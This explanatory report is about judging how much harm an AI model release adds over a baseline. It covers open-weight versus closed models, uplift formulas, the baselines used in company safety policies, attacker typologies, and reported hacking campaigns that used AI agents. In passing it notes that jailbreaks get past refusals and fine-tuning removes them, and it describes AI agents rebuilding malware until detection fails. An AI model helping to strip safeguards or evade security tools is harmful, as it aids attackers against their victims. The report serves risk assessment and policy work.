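# Estimating what attackers could do without a given AI model release

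## What is being estimated when a release is judged?

Before a company releases an AI model, it has to judge how much harm the model could help people do, and governments sometimes make the same judgement. The harms are mostly deliberate, such as attacks with biological agents, break-ins to computer systems, and fraud. People attempted all of these before AI models existed and will keep attempting them whether or not a particular model is released. The judgement therefore depends on how much further attackers would get with the model than without it, and a list of the harmful things the model can help with does little to settle that. How far attackers would get without the model, known as the counterfactual, is the harder part to establish, and most of the evidence on it comes from biology and cybersecurity.

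### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model responds to any input. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or programming interface, which makes it a closed model. If the developer publishes the file for anyone to download, the model is open-weight. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer this term to the more common "open source" because most such releases leave out the training data and code.

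The distinction matters because most safeguards (measures that stop a model from helping with harm) depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and ban accounts that repeatedly make harmful requests. Filters and bans run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to a downloaded copy. The copy is still trained to refuse, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals by training the model further on data they choose (fine-tuning).

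*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) names five properties that set open-weight models apart: more people can get them, users can customise them more freely, they run on the user's own hardware, the developer cannot take them back, and the developer cannot see or moderate how they are used. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, soon after Meta offered them to researchers for non-commercial use, which shows how little control a licence gives. A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but a mistaken decision to release them is permanent.

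Closed models can also cause harm. Users bypass their refusals with cleverly worded prompts (jailbreaks), and some developers let customers fine-tune the models, which can also weaken the safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a closed release is inherently safe.

### Uplift, absolute risk and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several conflicting uses of the term. RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute means what bad actors could do with a model in the real world, and OpenAI has used the word for the gain of one model version over the last. OpenAI's usage compares models, and a model can improve a good deal without making anyone who uses it more dangerous.

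Uplift differs from risk in that it concerns ability rather than harm. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call the total amount of risk "absolute risk" and the difference in risk relative to some baseline "marginal risk". The baseline is the set of tools, models and help that the analyst assumes an attacker has without the release. They argue that marginal risk is usually easier to measure, because a comparison can be meaningful even when the absolute figures are uncertain. Nobody has good figures for the absolute probability of catastrophes, they say, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context.

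### The quantity sought

For one kind of attacker, the expected harm in a year is the number of attempts (N), times the chance that an attempt succeeds (p), times the harm done by a success (D). The analyst works this out twice, once for the world with the release and once for the world without it, takes the difference, and adds up the differences over all the kinds of attacker:

Added harm = Σ (N₁ × p₁ × D₁ − N₀ × p₀ × D₀)

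The subscript 1 marks the world with the release, and 0 marks the world without it. Each kind of attacker needs separate treatment because a lone novice and a state laboratory differ on every term. A model that doubles the novice's chance of success may not improve the laboratory's.

A release can change any of the three terms. People worry most about p, but a model might also raise N, by making an attack look feasible to someone who would otherwise not have tried, or raise D, by making a successful attack larger. It can also lower p again if defenders use the same model.

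Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work out one version of the calculation in detail. Their attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. They hold the number of attempts (a) and the damage per success (D) fixed, and let the AI model act through time alone. Write p(t) for the chance of success after t units of work, and f(t) for the distribution of the time attackers are willing to put in. The risk is then

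R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers, patient and impatient. The analyst computes R twice, once with the curve p(t) for a world without the AI assistant and once with the curve for a world that has it, and takes the difference. If the assistant saves work, the second curve rises sooner, and some people who would have given up too early now succeed.

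Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, and they describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They add that an analyst can choose every assumption to err on the side of caution. Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that the number of attempts is the same with or without the release. If a release leads new people to try, all their successes are additional, including those they could have achieved with older tools. Using the higher number of attempts in both cases does not fully fix this, because the subtraction then removes successes that would not have happened without the release.

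### An invented example

The following figures are made up to show the arithmetic. Suppose that one kind of attacker makes 100 attempts a year. The success rate would be 1% with the internet alone, 2% with the AI models that are already public, and 2.4% with the new model.

The release adds 1.4 successes a year compared with the internet alone, and 0.4 compared with the models already public. Both figures are correct. The difference of one success a year is the contribution of the earlier models, and if those are open-weight, no decision about the new one can undo it. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call the two starting points a pre-AI and a post-AI baseline. Which of them a developer ought to use is a separate dispute.

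Expressed as a ratio, the new model multiplies successes by 2.4 on the first comparison and by 1.2 on the second. A 20% increase can be trivial or terrible, so *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If there were 10,000 attempts a year in the example above, the increase from 2% to 2.4% would mean 40 more successes.

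Small increases can also add up. If five successive releases each added 0.4 successes a year, the yearly total would rise from two to four, though each release might have looked acceptable when its developer assessed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contains the same warning about judging releases one at a time.

### The world without the release

The effect of a release is the difference between what attackers can do with the model and what they could do without it. Nobody can observe both, because the developer either releases the model or withholds it. Every attempt to measure the effect of a policy or a medicine has the same problem, and the usual solution is a control group. Researchers give the model to some randomly chosen participants and withhold it from the rest, then use the second group's results to estimate what would happen without the model.

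This remedy covers only part of the formula. A trial can estimate p₁ and p₀ for volunteers on a harmless substitute task, but not how many people would attempt a real attack or how much damage they would do. Records of past attacks are of limited help here, because serious successes are rare and many failed attempts never come to light. So Williams and colleagues are right that a comparison is easier to make than an absolute estimate, but the advantage is largest for ratios. Anyone who wants the added harm in lives or money still needs N and D, the same uncertain numbers that make absolute risk so hard to estimate.

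The analyst also has to decide what resources attackers would have without the release. The most basic are search engines and published literature such as textbooks, journal articles and manuals. Kapoor and colleagues point out that open language models can give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing pandemics, and that the same information is on the public internet. In cybersecurity, attackers would also have software much older than today's AI, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until something breaks.

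The list should also include other people. An attacker with money can hire an expert, and a group can recruit one. For such an attacker, a model that gives expert advice saves a salary, which helps, but much less than the same advice would help an attacker who had no expert.

The baseline also includes AI models that are already public, both open-weight models and closed ones whose safeguards a determined user can get round. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared OpenAI's planned open-weight release with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all of which anyone could already download. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it would have no useful way to intervene afterwards. An older model counts towards the baseline only to the extent that attackers would actually use it, which depends on their behaviour as much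 as on the model's capability.

Finally, an attacker could wait for another developer to release a comparable model. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than one year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If a comparable model is coming anyway, a release adds only the extra harm done before that model arrives. In the invented example, if another developer would have published an equally capable model six months later, the 0.4 extra successes a year come to 0.2 in all. This reasoning is sound for a single release by a developer whose choice doesn't affect what others release, but it is much harder to accept when every developer uses it, because each can then excuse its own release by pointing to the others'.

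### Where the marginal-risk approach came from

The marginal-risk approach to open models comes from the 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. At the time researchers were reaching opposite conclusions about the same models, and the paper traces much of the disagreement to comparisons that nobody had spelled out. Borrowing from threat modelling in computer security, the authors set out six steps for analysing any one kind of misuse:

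1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how an attacker would carry it out, who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, that is, of what open models add once steps 2 and 3 are on the table.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition, since defenders adapt and may use the models too.
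6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The first step specifies the type of attacker in the formula, the second and third describe the world without the release, and the fourth and fifth describe the world with it, after defenders have had time to respond.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven existing studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, against these steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. Gopal and colleagues (2023), for example, described clearly how people without training might use a model to obtain a dangerous pathogen, but did not compare this with what the internet already offers. Musser (2023) showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write but left out the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues think probably matters more. Only the study by Thiel and colleagues (2023), on computer-generated sexual abuse images of children,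 covered every step. The seven studies are a small, hand-picked set, and a study did not have to attempt a comparison to be included. With steps missing, the other six studies cannot on their own show that open models add risk, though Kapoor and colleagues say the gaps do not make them wrong.

The paper also applies the method to two cases and reaches opposite conclusions. It finds a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users can tune open image models to a particular person and run them on an ordinary laptop or phone. It finds a low marginal risk for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. That second judgment applies to the models of early 2024 and explicitly assumes that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. A reader today has to check that assumption before applying the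 judgment to current models. The paper does not present the six steps as a complete rule for release decisions, since they leave out the benefits of a release and any danger that nobody has yet thought of.

The idea entered US policy within months. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, had to report to the President on open-weight models, and on 30 July 2024 NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor them without restricting those then available. NTIA's *Background* chapter sets three conditions for counting a risk as marginal. It must exceed the risk with closed weights; the risk from search engines, other non-AI technology and lesser AI models; and the risk from open weights already in circulation. In the invented example, this demanding standard rules out the figure of 1.4 and leaves at most 0.4, or less if a closed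 release of the same model would have given attackers some of the same help. NTIA added that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute one more.

By this standard, NTIA's *Recommendations* found the evidence in 2024 too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA proposed that the government track the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its arrival in an open-weight one. The runway matters because most research on what models can do uses models that have already been released. Evidence strong enough to justify withholding a model's weights may therefore appear only after the developer has published them.

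## Which baseline should a new model be compared with?

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any release that would lead to at least one more successful attack a year. The model in the invented example above adds 1.4 successful attacks a year compared with the internet alone, and 0.4 compared with the AI models already public. It therefore needs the safeguards only if the baseline is the internet alone. Developers and researchers use at least six baselines, and comparing a model with each one measures something different.

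### The internet alone

In the simplest comparison, the control group has only the internet, so the difference in performance between the groups shows how much the model helps beyond search engines and published literature. Most people probably have this comparison in mind when they ask whether AI makes attacks easier.

Comparing a new model with internet search alone is harder to arrange than it was a few years ago, because search engines now place AI-written answers above their links and researchers have to block those as well as chatbots. A bigger limitation is that this comparison attributes all the help AI gives to the new model, even if an older public model would have given the same help.

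Researchers cannot recruit ransomware gangs or intelligence agencies for a trial, so they use records to estimate the no-AI baseline for these attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for scenarios that range from phishing by the least capable attackers to espionage by the most capable. It first estimates every risk factor assuming that nobody makes significant use of AI, and links the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. It then estimates the factors again assuming that all the attackers use AI fully. The difference between the two sets of estimates measures what AI as a whole adds, which is much more than any single release adds.

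*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that no-AI figures come from the historical frequency of attacks, case studies, incident reports and expert review. These sources will get harder to use because some attackers now use AI, so recent records no longer describe a world without it, and older records predate current defences.

### A fixed past year

A developer can also compare a model with the technology of a stated year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for biological and chemical weapons, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions the best AI models of 2023. A fixed year shows how far the danger has risen since then, and because the baseline stays the same, results from different years are comparable. In its 2025 report on risk thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that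 includes both companies, lists this consistency as the main advantage of fixed standards.

How much a new model appears to add depends a good deal on the baseline year. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so a 2021 baseline includes very little AI help and a 2023 baseline includes some. A new model no better than the best of 2023 adds nothing to a 2023 baseline, but it adds to a 2021 baseline everything it offers beyond the tools of that year.

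Researchers cannot fully recreate the conditions of 2021, because they can take away participants' AI tools but not the papers, videos and software published since. To recreate 2023, they would also have to supply that year's models, and operators can retire the closed ones. The Frontier Model Forum adds that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper since 2021, for example, anyone making a literal comparison with that year would wrongly attribute the effect of the lower prices to AI.

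### Human experts

Evaluators often give a model and a group of specialists the same tasks to see whether the model could substitute for scarce experts. Under the current version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), a model that matches human experts on professional-level hacking challenges is then tested on more complex and realistic attacks.

An expert's score does not show what an attacker would achieve without the model, because most attackers are not experts. A model that scores well below experts might still help a novice a lot, and one that scores above them might add little for a laboratory that already employs experts. These tests also tend to measure knowledge, but an attacker may instead lack materials or manual skill.

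The comparison is counterfactual only if the analyst also assumes who else could have helped the attacker. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons includes such an assumption. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

### The developer's previous model

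The easiest comparison is with the developer's previous version of the model, because the developer has full access to both and can run the same tests on each. Williams and colleagues cite the UK AI Safety Institute's 2024 evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. The comparison shows what changed in the new version, and so whether the old safety assessment still holds. Meta presumes that a model with only minor modifications keeps the original's risk rating.

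A small increase in capability over the previous model is reassuring only if the previous model was safe, and many small increases can add up. Comparing a model with its predecessor can also miss a change in how the developer releases it. If a company publishes the weights of a model that it used to offer only as a service, the measured difference is zero because the capabilities are identical, yet attackers can now remove the refusals. Tse and colleagues therefore include the release mode among the changes that should prompt new tests, along with changes to training data, model architecture and the tools a model can use.

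### The best open-weight model

Models that people can already download are the firmest baseline that includes AI, because nobody can take those copies back. Tse and colleagues agree that a release adds little risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, but they note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare new models with what is already available.

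For a fair comparison, evaluators have to remove the refusals from both models, supply the same tools and put the same effort into elicitation, which means drawing out what each model can do. If they fine-tune their own model for a dangerous task but test the rival as downloaded, they will overestimate how much the new release adds, and if they do the reverse, they will underestimate it. Baseline models should be judged by the same standard that Tse and colleagues recommend for an open-weight release, which is what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it through fine-tuning.

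The best model on a leaderboard may also be out of reach for some attackers. Tse and colleagues point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A state laboratory's baseline should include such a model, but a lone novice's baseline should include it only if someone else hosts it or publishes a smaller version. An equally capable new model that runs on a laptop could therefore add a lot to what the novice can do.

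### A competitor's closed model

Developers compare a new model with other companies' models to find out whether attackers could get the same help from them. A closed model counts towards the baseline only to the extent that attackers can get past its safeguards, and it may stop counting if its operator fixes the weakness they exploit or withdraws the model.

This baseline is also the hardest to measure. An outside evaluator usually cannot switch off refusals in a rival's model, so the model may refuse tasks it is capable of doing. A developer can rely on the rival's published results instead, but Williams and colleagues observe that these may be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on methods that do not match the developer's own.

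Tse and colleagues use the leading closed models more modestly, to decide how much testing an open-weight release needs. A release that would surpass those models gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that would equal them gets standardised tests, and one well below them gets a simplified evaluation. A rough comparison may be good enough for this, but a developer that underestimates its model will give it lighter tests, which are less likely to reveal the mistake.

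### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen describe two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems; their example is a world with only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

By this definition, the internet alone is a pre-AI baseline, and so is a fixed past year if it is early enough. The best open-weight model and a competitor's closed model are post-AI baselines. A developer's previous model is a full post-AI baseline only if no other available model is more dangerous. A comparison with human experts can't be classified until the analyst decides what AI the experts may use.

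Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify which kind of baseline they use. They recommend that developers state this explicitly. Much of the confusion comes from phrases such as "existing tools". In 2021 this meant search engines and ordinary software, but today most readers would include chatbots. A company can therefore move from a pre-AI to a post-AI baseline without changing the wording of its policy, and its threshold then becomes harder to cross each time another developer releases a better model.

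### How company policies word their thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Williams and colleagues collected the relevant wording from six companies' policies in October 2025, and Meta and Anthropic have since rewritten theirs. The version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* current at the time of the survey had the most demanding test. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, both from February 2025, use different tests of what a model adds to the tools people already have.

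| Policy | What the company looks for | What it compares the model with | Fixed year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 (since replaced) | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | The world without this particular model | None |
| Meta, April 2026 | The model could "substantially contribute to" such a scenario | Varies within the policy | None |
| Amazon, February 2025 | "Material uplift" towards weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | None |
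| Microsoft, February 2025 | Marginal uplift, as one factor in an overall judgement | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of the stated year | 2021 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Ability to replace scarce specialists in developing novel weapons | What a team would otherwise need | 2023, given as an example |

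Microsoft has the clearest post-AI baseline, under which a new Microsoft model of any given ability adds less to what is already available as open-weight models improve. Amazon's example of internet search suggests a pre-AI baseline, but Williams and colleagues note that Amazon's term "existing tools" might include other models.

OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background and uses 2021 as the baseline year, so a rival's release cannot make this threshold harder to cross. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI compares its researchers' output with what they could do in 2024. It gives no baseline year for cyberattacks. A model reaches the "High" level there if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, but it is unclear from the definition what happens if a rival's model has already removed them.

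OpenAI was still applying these levels in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that a new model had reached the higher "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. That level needs no baseline because it describes what a model can do by itself, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems.

Anthropic now gives less prominence to a fixed baseline year. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic used a 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, before taking safeguards into account. According to its list of revisions (Anthropic, 2026), the company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised the threshold for novel weapons in May. The July version gives 2023 as an example in a footnote to that threshold. The test for known weapons is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, and it has no baseline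 year.

Meta's new policy mixes the two kinds of baseline. Its list of catastrophic outcomes uses a pre-AI baseline. To qualify, an outcome must be "net new", which means that nobody could currently bring it about, at that scale or cost, with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. Yet Meta defines an uplift study with a post-AI baseline, as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. A scenario can therefore make the list because it is impossible without AI, and a study can still find that the new model hardly helps, because the control group had AI too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Meta, described the net-new test differently in 2025, counting other frontier models among the existing tools.

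### Two models that would each suffice

Under its 2025 policy, quoted by Williams and colleagues, Meta rated a model "critical" only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". The model therefore had to be necessary for the scenario, whereas Amazon's "material uplift" standard requires only a large enough improvement.

The two tests can disagree even if only one AI model exists. Suppose that model raises a group's chance of carrying out an attack from 2% to 20%. Almost anyone would call this tenfold increase material, but the model is not strictly necessary, because the group might have succeeded without it.

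With a second model the gap widens. Suppose that a group cannot carry out an attack using the internet and every older tool, but that it could with either of two new models, A and B:

| Models available | Can the group carry out the attack? |
|---|---|
| Neither | No |
| A only | Yes |
| B only | Yes |
| Both | Yes |

Once models A and B are both available, taking away either one would not prevent the attack, because the group could use the other. Neither model is therefore critical, although the attack was impossible before the two existed.

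Compared with internet search, however, each model turns the group's certain failure into success, so both clearly provide material uplift. This result depends on the baseline as well as on the word "material", because A's uplift is also zero if its developer counts B among the existing tools. Meta's wording was doubly hard to satisfy because it required the model to be necessary and also included every rival model in the baseline.

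The order of release also matters. If A is ready first, it is necessary for the attack, and its developer has to act. If the developer withholds A, B is necessary when it is ready, and the rule works as intended. The rule fails once either model has been released, or when each developer assumes that the other will release.

Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill without its contribution. Courts in some jurisdictions still hold every company liable, dropping the usual requirement that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct.

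Meta's old policy was less permissive than its critical level alone suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that the lower levels depended on the amount of uplift. The policy barred the release of a model at the "high" level. The necessity test applied to the most drastic response, stopping development.

In the 2026 version, a model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it. A and B could both meet that description. "Uniquely enable" remains one of two ways to reach the critical level, and Meta now defines it as being an essential controlling factor. Meta also softened the consequences, changing "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" at the high level and "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level. More models should cross Meta's thresholds than before, but crossing one no longer rules out a release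 if Meta judges its safeguards sufficient.

### One decision or the total danger

The argument for a post-AI baseline is that it measures what a developer can change by withholding a model. Attackers without the model would turn to the best alternative, so withholding it prevents only the harm beyond what that alternative allows. A developer that counted all the harm AI adds would take credit for preventing attacks that would happen anyway. Withholding a model also takes it away from defenders and ordinary users. The Frontier Model Forum makes the related point that fixed standards can hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on.

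This argument is strong as long as the alternative is equivalent and attackers would use it. Even then, it leaves out that hospitals and network defenders have to cope with every attack, whichever model the attackers used. In the invented example, successes have risen from 1 to 2.4 a year since before AI. A pre-AI baseline shows this whole rise, most of which a developer conceals by reporting only the latest increase of 0.4.

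The discussion under a forum post called *marginal risk is bs* considers three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. With only two of them, it would be 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Each developer can therefore correctly say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points to the risk. These contributions add up to 9.6 points, far less than the total risk of 99.2%.

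The right baseline therefore depends on who is deciding, because it should include everything the decision-maker cannot change. For a single developer, this includes its rivals' models. A government that can set rules for all developers should exclude the models its rules would restrict, but include the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. In the case of models A and B, a government able to restrict both should compare the world with both to the world with neither, and it would find that all of the harm depends on its decision.

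Developers can also use the two kinds of baseline at different stages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's 2025 policy did roughly this, using a fixed 2023 baseline to decide whether a model was dangerous and making some allowance for other developers' practices in setting the required safeguards. A fixed baseline suits the first purpose because other companies' releases of dangerous models should not by themselves weaken a warning.

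A trial can supply both figures if one group of participants has the internet alone, a second also has the existing AI models, and a third has the new model as well. But the trial may have to be very large. With the success rates in the invented example and the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), telling 2.4% from 1% takes about 1,300 people in each group, and telling 2.4% from 2% takes about 21,000. Trials that use practice tasks with higher success rates need far fewer people, but a smaller difference is always harder to detect. A small trial with a post-AI baseline is therefore likely to find no significant uplift even when the new model does help.

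## Who are the attackers, and what can they do already?

The same model helps some attackers much more than others, so analysts describe each kind of attacker before they estimate uplift. They usually describe attackers by skill, money, time, equipment, access to materials, organisation and intent.

Most of these factors affect the chance that an attempt succeeds, and some can stand in for others. Money buys equipment and expert help, but a patient person can slowly learn skills that a rich one would pay for. Materials are harder to replace, because a model can explain a controlled substance but cannot supply it. A group can divide the work, but each member is another person who might talk to the police. Intent mainly determines how many people try at all.

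AI models can supply knowledge and, now that they can carry out long tasks by themselves, labour. These are most of what a hacker needs, but someone trying to make a biological weapon also needs equipment, materials and practical laboratory skill. A model that transforms hacking may therefore make much less difference to biological weapons development.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) ranks the operations hackers might mount to steal an AI company's models, using five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same levels to the theft of research secrets. Each level covers operations of roughly the strength shown here.

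| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security training | Days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees |
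| OC4 | 100 specialists from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the help of a state | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Because the levels rank operations, one attacker can work at several levels. A capable gang that scans the whole internet for easy victims is working at OC2. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so most of a state's targets never face its most capable operations.

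The budgets are easy to misread because, as RAND points out, a state that has already built its tools pays far less for one more attack than the tools cost to develop. A model that makes hacking tools cheaper to build should therefore help such a state less than it helps a gang starting from nothing.

OC3 groups crime syndicates with insiders because defending against either takes a similar investment. This grouping is less useful for estimating uplift, because a model could supply the hacking skill that a disgruntled employee with access may lack, whereas a syndicate already has that skill but lacks access. The levels also don't cover laboratories or pathogens, so they don't apply to biology.

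### Attacks as chains of steps

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, offer a simple model for biology. They treat the release of a dangerous organism as a chain of independent steps, all of which must succeed. Actors differ in "power", which stands for resources and ability together. The number of actors falls steeply as power rises (a power law), and the chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. If all the steps are equally hard, the expected number of releases by actors of power x is proportional to

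N(x) × s(x)ⁿ

where N(x) is the number of such actors, s(x) is their chance of completing one step, and n is the number of steps.

The length of the chain matters a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of success at every step, and one powerful actor has a 90% chance. With two steps, the expected number of successes is 10 for the weak actors together and 0.81 for the powerful one. With five steps, it is 0.01 for the weak actors and 0.59 for the powerful one.

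Sandberg and Nelson conclude that if a biological release occurred, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, although weak actors are far more numerous. If a release requires fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the likelier source. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits what an attacker can do. A model that writes excellent plans adds little for an attacker whose main obstacle is the laboratory work, but one that helps with the laboratory work could add a great deal.

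Assuming that the steps are independent probably underestimates the threat from weak actors. Some of them will be better than average at every step, so more will complete the whole chain than we would estimate by multiplying the success rates for each step.

### Novices, experts and states

The case for worrying most about novices is that there are far more of them than experts. Suppose that one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if given the means. A country of 300 million people would then contain 300 of them, but if 200,000 of its people have doctorates in biology, we would expect only 0.2 of them in that group. The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* places most of the risk with poorly resourced attackers for this reason. On this view, bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology was out of reach, and many people and groups would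 be motivated to use it if it became widely available.

Novices need help with nearly every step, and in the largest published laboratory trial AI models did not significantly raise the number who finished. Experts need much less help. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate training in science, and the FBI concluded that a senior US biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Experts also know what to ask a model and can recognise a wrong answer, so they are likely to benefit from a better model before novices do. A developer that waits for novices to succeed in trials may therefore learn of the danger late.

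People with some training fall between the two, and they may matter most. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers lone attackers and viruses as complex as influenza. He estimates that, without advanced AI, 20% of the about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology could make such a virus in a laboratory, as could 1% of the 20 million people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering and 0.1% of 200 million others. He also assumes that a capable person with a doctorate is ten times as likely to try in a given year as one with a bachelor's degree.

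Multiplying these figures gives the expected number of attempts by people able to do the work, before subtracting those the authorities would stop. People with doctorates account for about half. Righetti then considers AI that coaches users through the laboratory work and the planning. The share of bachelor's graduates who could succeed rises from 1% to 11%, and the capable ones become twice as likely to try. Bachelor's graduates then account for about 70% of the attempts, and people with doctorates for less than 10%. All these inputs are judgements with wide margins of error, but they make it plausible that the most worrying group changes as models improve.

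The tools novices use are also becoming harder to separate from those experts use. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, explains that biosecurity researchers used to say chatbots "raise the floor" for novices while specialised biological models "raise the ceiling" for experts. General-purpose AI agents can now operate the specialised models, so novices can make some use of the experts' tools and experts can test many more designs.

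States, finally, may gain little from a public release. A weapons programme already has staff and laboratories, and a wealthy government can train its own AI models. So a state could contribute a lot to the absolute risk but very little to the marginal risk of a particular model. This argument is convincing where a model supplies knowledge but weaker where it supplies labour, since even a large intelligence agency has more targets than people to attack them.

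### What hackers do with AI

AI companies can see some of what attackers already do from how their closed models are used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Russian-speaking spies, whom Anthropic links to a group known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The spies' AI agents checked whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it.

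Anthropic had already reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude Code tool against about thirty targets in 2025 and broke into a few of them. Google has found the same interest in its Gemini model. *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* (Infosecurity Magazine, February 2026) reports that many government-backed groups now use AI throughout an attack, especially to study targets and deceive people. States evidently think public models are worth using. The Russian group could presumably have paid programmers to rebuild its malware, so it mainly gained speed and cheap labour.

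The change looks larger for criminals. Anthropic describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic concludes that individuals are now running campaigns that a year earlier would have required many skilled people. If so, one person with a model can mount an operation that RAND would have associated with a team, and OC3 operations no longer come only from syndicates and insiders.

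That conclusion is the investigators' judgement, since nobody ran the same campaigns without AI for comparison. Anthropic also uses "uplift" more broadly here to mean the additional harm caused with AI, and assesses it by an operation's speed, scale and depth.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave risk scores from 0 to 100 to 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Up to 35 points reflect the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 what the model could contribute, and up to 30 the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second.

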